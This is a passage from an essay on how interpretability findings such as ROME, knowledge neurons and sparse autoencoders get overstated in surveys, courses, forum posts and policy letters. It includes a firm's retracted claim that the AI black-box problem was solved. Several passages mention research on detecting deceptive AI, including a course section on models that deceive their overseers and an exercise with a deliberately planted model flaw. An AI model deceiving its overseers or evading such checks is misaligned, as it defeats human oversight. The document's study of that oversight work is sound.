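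The survey's description of SAEs varies in the same way. Section 3.5 says that SAEs produce thousands of monosemantic features, "though many extracted features may be non-causal or illusory". Section 5.2 says that many features are "substantially more monosemantic than individual neurons", which is very close to what Bricken and colleagues claimed. Section 6.2, which explains how SAEs work, says without qualification that they extract monosemantic features, and its diagram's caption calls them "human-interpretable". The section on failure modes starts five pages later. A reader who wants to learn what an SAE is would probably go straight to section 6.2, which has the least careful wording of the three.

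*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* makes a smaller error of this kind in a figure caption, which swaps the direction of patching that tests whether a part is sufficient with the one that tests whether it is necessary. The accompanying text explains both correctly.

### A caveat where readers need it

Cao and colleagues put their main caveat at the start of the subsection on editing a model by first locating facts, where they call it an "assumption" that "knowledge is locally stored". They then say Dai and colleagues' edits have a "relatively low but nontrivial success rate", which is accurate, since the method produced the new answer about a third of the time. They also describe ROME accurately. They say it connects a fact to a key and a value in "one of the middle MLP layers" and changes them there, and they do not suggest that the layer depends on a trace of that fact.

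They end by warning that both methods rest on a hypothesis about locality "which has not been widely confirmed yet", so changing certain weights may affect unrelated knowledge. Readers learn both what is uncertain and what could go wrong as a result. Nishi and colleagues, among others, later found side effects of roughly this kind.

The survey is not always careful. Cao and colleagues write that middle MLP layers play "a decisive role", and they report that "a significant amount of knowledge is stored in the intermediate layers" on the basis of a probing study, which cannot show storage. Quoted alone, these sentences would make them sound as confident as the later surveys. But they end their discussion of where knowledge is located by calling the question "an open problem", and they note that the findings apply to particular kinds of knowledge and particular models.

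Four surveys are too few to show that surveys have become less cautious since 2023. Caution was also easier for Cao and colleagues, because the ROME paper was only about a year old and it was natural to treat its claim as new. By 2026 Barez and colleagues were calling the paper's method one of two "classic" methods of its kind, and people seldom ask whether a classic has been confirmed. Still, the later authors had much more evidence that tracing doesn't always show where editing will work, and they say less about it in the passages where they explain editing or tracing.

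### Where the strong sentences come from

Comparing texts can't reveal why someone chose a word, but carelessness doesn't explain these surveys' wording very well. Barez and colleagues warn at length about false confidence, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* criticises researchers for relying on a few convincing examples.

A better explanation is that surveys of this kind are organised by method. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* presents causal tracing to show how patching works, so the natural limitations to mention are those of patching itself, such as the compute it needs. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing helps with editing, rather than proposing a new method for either, and a survey with one chapter on locating and another on changing has no obvious place for that. The order of the chapters in this survey even implies that locating does help. The survey calls localization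 "diagnosis" and steering "intervention", and says that the first provides "the necessary foundation" for the second. Unlike a doctor, who needs a diagnosis before treating a patient, ROME can change an answer at almost any layer without localization.

A survey section called "Where do models store facts?" could hardly describe Meng and colleagues' work without mentioning the replies to it. Cao and colleagues came closest to organizing a survey this way. They divided theirs into stages in the life of knowledge and ended most main sections by discussing what was still unknown.

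Surveys also simplify claims because space is limited. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* covers more than 200 papers and tags each in a table with the methods it used. A tag can show that a paper used causal attribution but not how far its conclusion holds. When Barez and colleagues fit three papers into one sentence, each gets a verb and a few words, and "found" is shorter than "hypothesized, on the basis of attribution scores in BERT". A short summary doesn't have to exaggerate, however. The experiments support "linked facts to neurons in MLP layers", which is just as short as "found that factual knowledge associations are stored in them".

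Some of the strongest words came from the original papers. Meng and colleagues used "reveals", "decisive" and "storing" in their abstracts, and Dai and colleagues chose the name "knowledge neurons". A survey that repeats these terms is faithful to the source, at least on the surface, but surveys rarely repeat the hedges that accompanied them, such as "we hypothesize". Researchers therefore have good reason to be more careful with abstracts than with any other part of a paper.

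Many of the caveats also appear in separate sections. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* has one on challenges, and Barez and colleagues have sections on limitations, SAE failure modes, risks and open problems. These sections are among the most valuable parts of both surveys because they cover problems that affect several methods at once. But they also encourage readers and authors to think that the problems have been dealt with. A warning that "mechanistic explanations may be incomplete" is true of almost everything in the field, so it gives readers no reason to doubt one sentence more than another.

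Worked examples also encourage simplification, because a good teaching example needs a clear outcome. The ROME example ends by stating that the edited model now responds correctly, although nobody ran the experiment. Barez and colleagues avoided this in their example of a medical chatbot that gives in to patients too easily, where they wrote that steering makes the model "less likely" to abandon its advice. The ROME example would have been better with the same qualification.

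### Devices that help

Barez and colleagues mark every citation by its publication status. Formally published work is orange, while preprints, technical reports, workshop papers and blog posts are green. They explain that green work hasn't been through formal peer review but isn't necessarily unreliable. The colours help with SAEs, because Anthropic published its two best-known papers on them on its own website. For the storage claim, the papers by Meng, Dai and Hase and their colleagues all appeared at peer-reviewed conferences, so they should all be orange, and the colours don't show that one of them challenges another. A mark for the type of evidence would be more useful here. For example, "P" could stand for probing, "I" for interventions on activations and "W" for changes to weights. A reader who saw a "P" beside the word "stored" would immediately have reason to doubt it.

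The same survey also uses red boxes for warnings. Its chapter on representations has a box about false positives when comparing two models and another about the weaknesses of steering, but the localization section between them has none. A warning there, or in the ROME example, would reach the people most likely to act on the claim.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* puts the field's main assumptions, starting with superposition, in numbered boxes labelled as hypotheses, so even readers who skim the page will see the label. Barez and colleagues do something similar and add that superposition "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact" in large language models. These labels work well for broad assumptions, but the claim that MLP layers store facts has no box of its own, perhaps because it looks like a result.

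Cao and colleagues' summary table of editing methods has a column for unforeseen side effects, with "yes" for knowledge neurons and "possible" for ROME. Many readers look at the tables first, and with a column like this, every method listed needs an entry on its weaknesses. A similar column could record whether anyone had tested the assumption behind each method.

Another good model is a passage in which Barez and colleagues describe how a claim developed. One team explained how small networks learn a type of mathematical operation. A second argued that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third showed that both were incomplete and proposed an account that covered them. In three sentences, readers learn that the first explanation was not final. The same treatment would suit the storage claim well.

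The same part of the survey advises researchers who find no deception circuit to report that they found none among the parts they examined, and to name those parts, rather than report that "no deception circuit exists". Positive claims can also be limited to what was tested. "Restoring middle MLP layers in GPT-2 XL brought back many correct answers" is hardly longer than "GPT models store facts in their middle MLP layers", and it will still be true if someone finds the facts elsewhere.

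Online surveys can also change after publication. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* promises to stay up to date, and Cao and colleagues maintain a list of papers alongside their survey. But such updates usually add new work, and adding Hase and colleagues to a list would not correct a sentence about Meng and colleagues in another chapter, which someone would have to revise separately. For the ROME example, the second stage could be replaced with about thirty words: "Average the traces of many facts to choose one layer for the model. In tests on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, tracing a single fact did not show where to edit it."

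## Reading lists, courses and forum summaries

A reading list can mislead people about a finding without misstating it. If a course assigns the ROME paper but not the reply by Hase and colleagues, its students won't learn from it that anyone has questioned whether tracing shows where to edit, even if everything they read is accurate. Many people start with a list or a course. According to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, a page advertising one of its free online courses, the organisation has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and its courses are "the main entry point into the AI safety field".

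### A forum post, its edit and its comments

In May 2021, a month after Dai and colleagues released their preprint on knowledge neurons, a user recommended it on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss new work. The user called it "probably the most exciting machine learning paper I've read so far this year" and listed neurons in BERT that "store relational facts" among the things it "demonstrates", although Dai and colleagues had offered storage only as a hypothesis. The user thought erasing whole types of fact had the most concrete use for safety, because if the method could be scaled up, developers might be able to make sure that an AI was not modelling humans or the future.

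A long comment disputed most of this. The commenter agreed that disturbing about six of BERT's roughly 40,000 MLP neurons could disrupt its recall of a fact. But removing those neurons cut the right answer's probability by only 40% (the published paper gives an average of 29%), so BERT evidently retained much of the information about the fact. Even if recall had failed completely, that would not have shown where the fact was stored, which is a problem with any ablation.

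The commenter also doubted that the neurons affected only their own facts. Removing 0.02% of BERT's neurons had lowered the probability of other right answers by 0.4%. BERT's training randomly switches off 10% of neurons at a time, so the model should work well without a few of them. The commenter calculated that, at the rate of that 0.4% loss, removing 10% of neurons would cut the right answer's probability fiftyfold. That figure seems wrong, since compounding a 0.4% loss 500 times gives about a sevenfold cut. The objection still holds, because even a sevenfold cut is more than one would expect from removing random neurons.

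The evidence on rewriting facts looked weakest. The commenter could find only three examples in the preprint and no overall success rate. In each example, the edit replaced a wrong answer with the right one, which BERT probably already considered likely. Adding a vector for the new answer at any active neuron should have some similar effect. The commenter guessed that the researchers had tried more edits and found the method brittle. The published paper reports a success rate of 34.4%, which fits that guess fairly well. It also reports that editing random neurons never produced the new answer, but many of those neurons were probably inactive, so this doesn't fully answer the objection.

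The post's author then added "Maybe not" beside the opening recommendation, calling the sceptical comment "quite reasonable". This edit was admirably open, but it doesn't explain which claims are in doubt, and the list of things the paper "demonstrates" stayed as it was. Someone who reads only the post will probably believe that BERT keeps each fact in a few neurons, where researchers can rewrite it. If they notice the edit, they will also learn that the author has become less enthusiastic. Only the comments explain which experiments are weak and why, but they are about the preprint, and the published paper has since addressed some of their complaints.

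### Six resources compared

Six resources that newcomers might use today show how differently people select and present the same papers. *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2* (2024) is by Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability work at Google DeepMind. *Unit 4* is part of BlueDot Impact's current course. *New ARENA material* (2026) announces the latest coding exercises from ARENA, a training programme in technical AI safety. JShollaj's *Awesome LLM Interpretability* (2023) is a list on the code-sharing site GitHub, where more than 1,100 users had starred it by October 2024. *Knowledge Neurons* is a glossary entry by Envisioning, a technology research institute, and *Actionable Interpretability* (2026) is the syllabus of a Northeastern University course.

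| Resource | Last revised | ROME | Knowledge neurons | SAE papers | Challenges listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda's second list | 2024 | Yes, as an exciting but flawed paper | No | Yes, among the "most promising tools" | Hase and colleagues |
| BlueDot Impact, practical part of the unit | Undated, current | No | No | One, optional | None |
| ARENA's announcement | February 2026 | No | No | Exercises on SAEs and on SAE circuits | None by name |
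| JShollaj | July 2024 | Only as code | No | Yes | Hase and colleagues |
| Envisioning | Undated | No | Yes, "proposed as the storage sites" of facts | No | Niu and colleagues |
| Northeastern University | Spring 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Heap and colleagues |

None of the six resources covers all three claims. Knowledge neurons have almost disappeared from these resources, although surveys still cite them. A reader who meets the term in a survey and then turns to a reading list will probably find neither the original paper nor the reply.

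### The rebuttal beside the original

Nanda's two lists show how much it matters to present a claim together with its challenge. In *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*, from October 2022, he called the ROME paper a strong contender for his favourite interpretability paper by anyone other than Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field. He wrote that causal tracing "demonstrates that certain computation is extremely localised in the model". He advised newcomers to study the tracing closely, including its appendix, and to skim or skip the editing. Sending readers to the appendix was useful because its result for single MLP layers fits poorly with "extremely localised". But readers who skipped the editing missed the paper's only experiments on weights.

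Hase and colleagues published their reply a few months later. Nanda eventually added a note to the first list, naming 15 entries he wanted to include, but the reply was not one of them.

In the 2024 list, he moved ROME to a section called "Paper Back-and-Forths", for exciting papers in which later work found subtle flaws. He describes the method, asks readers to spot the problem, and hides his answer in a simple cipher so they can think first. His answer, much like the explanation Hase and colleagues suggest, is that ROME drowns out the old fact instead of deleting it, so the choice of layer hardly matters. He then lists the reply by Hase and colleagues, followed by a paper showing that an edit can leak into unrelated text. In that paper's example, an edited model completes "The Louvre is cool. Obama was born in" with "Rome".

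Nanda's treatment of ROME is the best in the six resources because it presents the challenge alongside the claim. He also tells readers not to prioritise reading either paper deeply, so many of them may know the dispute only from his few sentences. His explanation for why the edits work is plausible, but Hase and colleagues present it only as a hypothesis.

The list is less careful elsewhere. It introduces activation patching as a way to find where a model's knowledge that Michael Jordan plays basketball "lives". But it also recommends a project in which Nanda and his colleagues tried to work out how MLP layers store facts and, in his words, "failed", because the answer seemed "cursed and complex". Someone who remembers that failure is unlikely to think researchers can simply look up where a fact is stored.

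JShollaj lists the reply by Hase and colleagues among the papers, but includes ROME only as software, in a different section. Readers therefore learn that causal tracing has limits before learning what it found. The annotation also says that editing in a different location can change "how a fact is stored". This overstates the effect, since an edit may override the old fact without changing how it is stored.

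Northeastern University's course covers SAEs well. In one session, students read a paper on extracting features alongside the one by Heap and colleagues, listed under its earlier title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The course pairs ROME with *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, which evaluates models after editing. This is a reasonable choice for a class on editing, but it leaves out whether tracing shows where to edit. The course partly makes up for such gaps by assigning one student to point out a paper's strengths and another to criticise it, so students should hear objections even when the syllabus omits a paper's published challenges.

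### Order and emphasis

Fithian (2026) introduces ROME in week 5 of *AI Interpretability*, a Berkeley reading group, as using "causal tracing to identify where factual associations live". The other reading that week is Heimersheim and Nanda's guide to activation patching, which should make students cautious about the word "live". *Towards Monosemanticity* is assigned in week 12, without a reading that challenges it. The last part of the course is called "Limits", but its readings are about AI systems that deceive their overseers. Students could easily conclude that the methods from earlier weeks work well as long as the model isn't deceptive.

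BlueDot Impact gave ROME less prominence in each of three versions of its material, without explaining why. In the 2023 course, *Unit 6* made ROME a core reading, with an annotation saying that the paper "demonstrates how concept-based interpretability may directly help with elements of alignment". Meng and colleagues did change weights in a meaningful way, but a reply by Hase and colleagues, which the unit did not include, had already cast doubt on how much their interpretability results had helped. In a later version, also called *Unit 6*, ROME was the eleventh of 21 optional readings. The practical part of the current unit starts with probes and does not list ROME.

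Each change probably improved the course, but no version includes a note for students that the claim had a problem. People who took the course in 2023 have no reason to revise what they learned, and the old page is still online. Nanda's approach is better here too, because he kept ROME on the list and explained what had gone wrong.

The later *Unit 6* did assign a strong critical reading, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, as core material, along with a list of ways interpretability might help. *Week 6* of the 2026 curriculum from MAIA, a student group at MIT, similarly asks students to give the strongest case for and against relying on interpretability to detect deceptive AI. These are good exercises, but they are about whether the field is useful, so a student could do very well on them and still believe that models store each fact in a known layer.

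### One-line descriptions

The last of the three paragraphs in Envisioning's glossary entry on knowledge neurons covers Niu and colleagues' work. It ends with a warning that a successful edit is an unreliable guide to where knowledge is stored, or whether it is stored at all. But the one-line summary at the top describes knowledge neurons as "editable to update or erase what a model recalls" and doesn't mention any dispute. The word "proposed" in the summary is a useful hedge on storage, but nothing qualifies "editable", although Dai and colleagues' own edits usually failed. Adding "disputed" would help people who read only the summary.

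Some of JShollaj's annotations are wrong. A post about how a small model completes Python documentation has the description of a paper on scaling laws, and the next entry has the Python post's description. A later copy still has the first mistake. Four papers, including one on sparse autoencoders, share a single link, so at least three of the links are wrong. Wrong links are worse in a reading list than in a survey, because clicking through to the original is the main way a list's readers can catch a bad summary.

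### Are simple lists good enough?

One defence of such lists is that beginners need somewhere simple to start. Nanda wrote his for people with limited time and says it is not a literature review. Newcomers also need to understand causal tracing before they can make sense of Hase and colleagues, so it is sensible to teach the claim first.

ARENA's older SAE exercises are usefully simple. In McDougall's *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders*, updated in October 2024, students train SAEs on a tiny model with five known features, and the SAEs eventually recover all five. Students can check the result against the right answer, which is impossible with a real language model. But they may come to expect this kind of success. A second exercise, based on the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, would be nearly as simple and would show students that an SAE can reconstruct its input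 well and still learn the wrong features.

The people who write ARENA's exercises also replicate a paper's results before turning them into exercises, according to *How ARENA course material gets made*, which few survey authors have time to do. Replication should catch experiments that don't work, but not results that people have misinterpreted, such as ROME's successful edits. The 2026 announcement promises exercises on how such work can fail, including one in which students have to explain why a steering experiment goes wrong. It also suggests that people use language models to get through the material faster and complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile, so some may skip the ones that would make them more sceptical.

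A simple summary can still include the challenge. Nanda explained the problem with ROME in a short paragraph, and "later work found that tracing a fact did not show where to edit it" would fit in almost any annotation.

Another defence is that lists can be quicker to correct than surveys, since one person can change a web page in a few minutes. The LessWrong author edited the post in response to a comment, and Nanda replaced his first list within two years and put a link to the new one at the top. But the correction often appears somewhere else. BlueDot's later *Unit 6* assigned a popular explainer on monosemanticity from the blog Astral Codex Ten as a core reading. *The Story So Far*, a later post on the same blog, reports that the 2023 advance turned out to be "muddled and subjective", but someone who follows the course link will get the earlier account.

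Most corrections also depend on one busy person. The last recorded change to JShollaj's list was in July 2024. Nanda has since written that his second list "direly needs an update", partly because his own views have changed. The list still describes SAEs as among the field's most promising tools, although Nanda later co-authored the negative results with Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues. He estimates that the list took him five to ten hours to write, and he reasonably considers that worthwhile even if people use it for only a year. But people keep reading a list after that, and adding a dated sentence at the top of the SAE section, with a link to the newer results, would take much less time than writing a third version.

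## What policymakers and the public were told

In November 2023, soon after President Biden issued an executive order on AI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent him an open letter about its concerns with regulation. Supporters of safety rules often point out that AI models are "black boxes", meaning nobody can follow the logic behind their answers. The firm wrote in the letter that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models.

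*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the sentence in full and notes that the firm did not say what the advancements were. The signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of Meta's AI research, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. According to the Press Herald, the heads of Replit, Mistral and Shopify also signed. An official could reasonably have assumed that at least one signatory had checked a claim about how AI works.

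### How the firm used the claim

Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, repeated the claim to a US Senate forum on 6 December 2023. He wrote in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem", again without naming any of them. Participants could each submit up to five pages (Bourgon, 2023, *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*). Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in his statement that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI.

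Casado's sentence appears in the first of three arguments against restricting open-source AI. He argues that open-source software is safe, and doesn't need heavy regulation, because thousands or even millions of people can inspect every line and find its flaws. The obvious objection is that although anyone can download an open language model's weights, nobody can read billions of numbers the way a programmer reads code. If the black-box problem had been solved, this objection would be much weaker.

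Even a complete solution would not have ensured the models' "integrity", because someone who understands a model perfectly can still change its weights and pass on a more dangerous version. The lack of a source is also awkward because Casado begins his statement by criticising people who warn about AI "with minimal or no data to substantiate their claims".

The firm made the same claim to a House of Lords committee studying large language models. It is unclear whether it did so before or after the letter to Biden. UK Parliament's *Large language models*, the inquiry's web page, gives a deadline of 5 September 2023 for evidence, which would put the firm's submission about two months before the letter. But *If Anyone Builds It* says the UK statement came later, and the reference numbers support this. The firm's evidence is number 114, while Google's is 95 and Microsoft's is 87, so the committee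 may well have accepted it after the deadline. It must have arrived by 29 January 2024, when the committee ordered the printing of a report that cites it.

Parts of *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models* closely match Casado's Senate statement, with "America's place as a technological beacon" changed to the UK's. The three documents therefore all make the same unsupported claim. Someone who came across it in both Washington and London might easily have taken it for a common view in the industry, much as readers of Greenberg's medical papers could mistake repeated citations for additional evidence.

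### Replies and retractions

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the claim "massively against the scientific consensus" and "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". He said almost any machine-learning researcher should have known it was false. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who worked on sparse autoencoders, expressed the usual view in 2024 when he said it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work".

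Two of the people behind the claim have since abandoned it. Carmack said that he "hadn't proofread" the letter and that the statement was "clearly incorrect", but that he didn't care much about the issue. Casado conceded, when pressed, that it was untrue. *Lies and deception* (Lovely and a co-author, 2024) reported that Casado still had the letter pinned to the top of his Twitter timeline several months later. *If Anyone Builds It* found no evidence that the firm or any signatory had contacted the US or UK government to correct the record. Officials who have the original letter on file are unlikely to see an admission made on social media.

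"Lies and deception" is mainly about the firm's campaign against a Californian AI bill, and it says that the firm "lied" to Biden. Its evidence for this is Nanda's comment and Casado's retraction, which show that the claim was false but not that the people who made it knew so at the time. Carmack's explanation suggests that he, at least, was careless. Signing a technical claim without reading it can mislead the officials who receive it as badly as lying would.

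### Were the laboratories partly to blame?

In May 2024, on the day Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the MIT researcher Stephen Casper criticised the company's publicity in a forum post, *EIS XIII*. He praised the paper's experiments but thought it oversold them with statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models." He argued that this kind of presentation had real consequences and seemed to have led to a claim in a policy memo that interpretability was solved.

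One commenter replied that if Casper meant the sentence from Andreessen Horowitz, the criticism was unfair because Anthropic's team had been clear that the problem was far from solved. The commenter quoted Chris Olah, who had told the New York Times that there were "lots of other challenges", and the paper's caveat that its measures may miss what researchers care about. A second commenter said the right conclusion was that Andreessen Horowitz was lying to governments, not that hype from Anthropic had misled it.

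Casper accepted that these points were basically fair and that Olah and his colleagues had described the remaining work well. But he still thought that when people in government believe interpretability has been solved, it is worth asking where they got the idea, and he expected headline claims to be part of the answer. He suggested that researchers write defensively, so that their statements are harder to misuse, but acknowledged that this might take more effort than it was worth.

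Part of Casper's original argument fails because every statement he quoted as overselling comes from the May 2024 paper, which appeared about six months after the letter to Biden and so cannot have influenced it. The reply cites Olah's remark and the paper's caveats, but these are also from May 2024, so they don't show what Anthropic was telling the public before the firm wrote its letter.

Casper also linked to an Anthropic post from October 2023, the month *Towards Monosemanticity* was released. The post could have influenced the letter to Biden, but it came too late for the UK evidence if the firm met the September deadline. That research concerned a one-layer transformer, and no one has shown that the firm relied on it. If it did, it went beyond simplification by presenting an encouraging result about a tiny model as a solution for all models.

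The surveys and reading lists that overstate Meng and colleagues' work all start from something the researchers found, so a reader can compare the two and see what changed. Andreessen Horowitz's sentence named no finding and is better described as advocacy worded to sound like research. Better abstracts might improve a survey, but they probably would not have stopped a firm that cited none, or a signatory who hadn't proofread the letter.

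Casper is still right about the headline. *Scaling Monosemanticity* studied one layer of one large model, Claude 3 Sonnet, so "large models" widens the scope, as did the summaries by language models that Peters and Chin-Yee counted. The body of the paper, on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, is more careful. It describes an SAE as giving "an approximate decomposition" of the model's activations and puts "explained" in quotation marks. Casper also cites a sentence in the paper saying the 2023 work showed that SAEs could "recover monosemantic features". Here Anthropic simplified its own earlier finding by leaving out the comparison with neurons, which Bricken and colleagues considered their main result.

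Another commenter on Casper's post thought that people outside Anthropic systematically overrated the team's papers and that the team could do more to prevent this. The commenter found this overrating especially worrying in a field that aims to detect subtle and dangerous failures. Others defended the publicity because eye-catching results draw people into the field. Both effects seem likely. A summary such as "SAEs found interpretable features in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet" would have excited students nearly as much and been harder for lobbyists to misuse.

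Anthropic did publish its doubts, but often where only specialists would see them. Olah described "The Next Five Hurdles" for the field in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), which asks readers to treat its contents like remarks at a lab meeting. Casper and members of Anthropic's team later co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with Nanda. Casper and Anthropic therefore disagreed about presentation, and nobody on either side thought interpretability was solved.

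### What other policy texts assumed

The House of Lords committee did not adopt the firm's claim in its report, *Large language models and generative AI*, published on 2 February 2024. In the United States, two groups urged the government to support interpretability research. The lab of David Bau, who co-wrote the ROME paper, did so in *AI Action Plan RFI*, a response to a government request for ideas. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, did so in *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on the subject, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, in 2025. In July 2026 Andreessen Horowitz and 24 other organisations signed a new letter on open models, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*.

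| Text | Status of interpretability | What the text argues for |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to Biden, November 2023 | Achieved | Less regulation, especially of open-source AI |
| Casado, December 2023 | Achieved | No restrictions on open-source AI |
| House of Lords, February 2024 | Under way | Proportionate rules and open competition |
| Bau Lab | Needed | Interpretability as "the Key to AI Leadership" |
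| Federation of American Scientists | Needed | Faster research, so that people can trust AI enough to use it |
| Amodei, 2025 | Needed, and promised within 5–10 years | More research, disclosure rules and export controls |
| NVIDIA and others, July 2026 | No claim | Support for open models |

The House of Lords committee cited Andreessen Horowitz's evidence on the commercial and strategic importance of AI. But in explaining how language models work, it still wrote that people typically describe them as black boxes, because "it is not always possible to trace exactly how" an input leads to an output. It added that efforts to understand them were under way.

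This is reassuring about how parliamentary inquiries handle bad evidence. The committee heard from 41 expert witnesses, and its specialist adviser was Michael Wooldridge, a computer science professor, so it was much better placed to spot the problem than an official reading the letter alone. If anything, "not always possible" is still too optimistic, because it suggests that researchers can usually trace how a model reached an answer. According to Amodei, nobody knows precisely why a model chooses one word over another.

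The two American proposals have almost the same goal as the firm's letter but start from the opposite premise. Casado warned that regulation would make the United States lose its lead in AI. Bau Lab argued that the lead depends on interpretability because current systems are black boxes, which stops people from building many ambitious applications. Bau co-wrote the ROME paper, so someone who had read only that GPT models store their facts in known layers might have expected him to be closer to the firm's view.

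The Federation of American Scientists also stresses adoption, quoting a 2021 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which warned that if AI systems are unpredictable, leaders will not adopt them and Congress will not fund them. The warning is a reason to want interpretability, but it is not evidence that any current method would make systems predictable enough.

By 2026 Andreessen Horowitz was arguing for open models without the false claim. The NVIDIA letter makes the same comparison with open-source software and says that a wide community can study models' behaviour and find their weaknesses. Testing a model's behaviour doesn't require understanding its internals. The letter also concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". In 2023 the firm had told Biden that the integrity of open-source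 models was assured. The case for open models evidently didn't depend on that claim, so it is harder to see why the firm included it.

### Amodei's essay

Amodei says explicitly that interpretability has not yet succeeded. He writes in the essay that people are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and that they are right to be. He hopes for something like an MRI scan for AI, which could find a wide range of problems in a model, including a tendency to deceive. He would "bet strongly" on having one within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

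His evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's research. He cites the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. He also describes circuits, which are groups of features that work together. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which then combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". Finally, he mentions an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

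The last example is the most relevant to a safety check, because the teams had to find a problem they didn't know about. But Amodei does not say how much the tools contributed. Someone had planted the flaw, and one that arises naturally in training might be harder to find.

Amodei simplifies some of the original papers' science in his essay. He writes that Anthropic was "able to find over 30 million features" in Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest SAE had about 34 million, but only about 12 million were ever active in the researchers' sample. He also presents superposition as something the team observed, although it remains a hypothesis. But he is careful when he describes features as "cleaner, more human-understandable concepts" than most single neurons provide, which is close to what Bricken and colleagues claimed, and when he says that the 30 million are probably a small fraction of the total.

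Amodei's strongest sentence comes near the end, where he argues for export controls on chips. He says a lead of even a year or two over China could give interpretability time to mature, and he notes in support that a year earlier researchers could not trace a network's thoughts or identify millions of concepts in it, but "today we can". Several pages before this, he had explained that researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, out of what he expected to be millions. A policymaker who went straight to the recommendations would get the more impressive version, just as someone who goes straight to Barez and colleagues' section on SAEs misses their warnings.

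Amodei asked for no more regulation than the science could support, although he had an interest in sounding optimistic, since he was recruiting researchers and openly hoped that interpretability would give Anthropic a commercial advantage. He opposed requiring companies to scan their models because the methods were so new that it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask" for. He preferred a rule that companies disclose how they test their models, which would be useful whether or not interpretability succeeded.

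The forecast has looked less secure since December 2026, when Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced Anthropic's shift from full explanations of networks to nearer-term safety work. The shift makes it less likely that the first successful scan will "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model, as Amodei hoped. A useful scan may still exist by 2030 or 2035, since it could detect many problems without explaining everything.

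### Headlines and what followed them

The New York Times covered Anthropic's work in May 2024, on the day the company released *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Casper suspected that Anthropic had arranged the timing. He thought the article presented the work to the public as exciting progress, but he also credited it with helpful criticism of the work's limits. In the article, Olah said that many challenges remained, but also that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". Olah's defenders on the forum quoted this sentence as proof of caution, but a reader could easily take only the good news from it.

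Two years later the same newspaper ran the headline "We Don't Really Know How A.I. Works. That's a Problem". The investment firm SignalFire says in its post *If we don't understand AI, how can we build it?* (2026) that the article describes how researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere are still struggling to map what happens inside models. The headline is fair but broad. Engineers know exactly what arithmetic a transformer performs and how training adjusts its weights, but they usually can't explain why that arithmetic produces a particular answer. Someone who saw only the headline might think that engineers don't understand the arithmetic or the training either.

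Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* has the opposite problem. Its headline could almost be a defence of Andreessen Horowitz, and its subtitle accuses the industry of pretending not to know how AI works. Yet the article accepts that there is a "real black box" in the connections between a network's neurons, and that Amodei described it accurately. It objects to claims of ignorance where the general explanation is already known. For example, it says that a chatbot that behaves badly in a test is continuing the kind of text it was given. That is a reasonable criticism of how companies talk, but "myth" is a poor word for a problem the article accepts is real.

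The If Anyone Builds It page answers the question in its title with "No." It suggests that interpretability is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th as far along as it needs to be, and that it has achieved less than a thousandth of the understanding engineers had of the chess computer Deep Blue. Neither figure is based on measurement, so they are advocacy too. But unlike the firm's letter, the page makes this clear by calling the first figure a guess and the second "not a calculated figure", which gives readers a fair chance to discount them.

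The page is at its best when it describes one experiment in detail. In 2024, language models often said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the lab Transluce looked at which parts of Llama 3.1 8B were most active when it made this mistake, and found that some were associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity linked to dates and Bible verses, the model gave the right answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book, writes that he applauded, but points out that the same mistake would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program. He adds that knowing which topics go with millions of activations is different from fully understanding even one of them.

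## How the criticisms were simplified in turn

Some sceptics of interpretability drop qualifications when they retell research, just as enthusiasts do. The crudest retellings would be that Hase and colleagues showed localization is useless, that Niu and colleagues refuted knowledge neurons, and that Google DeepMind gave up on SAEs. Later writers do say something close to the third, but the first two are rarer, at least in research papers.

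### "Almost nothing" about where to edit

Hase and colleagues themselves wrote some of the strongest statements of their result. They write in their abstract that tracing results "do not provide any insight" into which MLP layer to edit. But in a short section on broader impacts near the end, they "consider it unlikely that interpretability results never give insight" into better editing methods. A writer who relies on the abstract could easily overstate the result.

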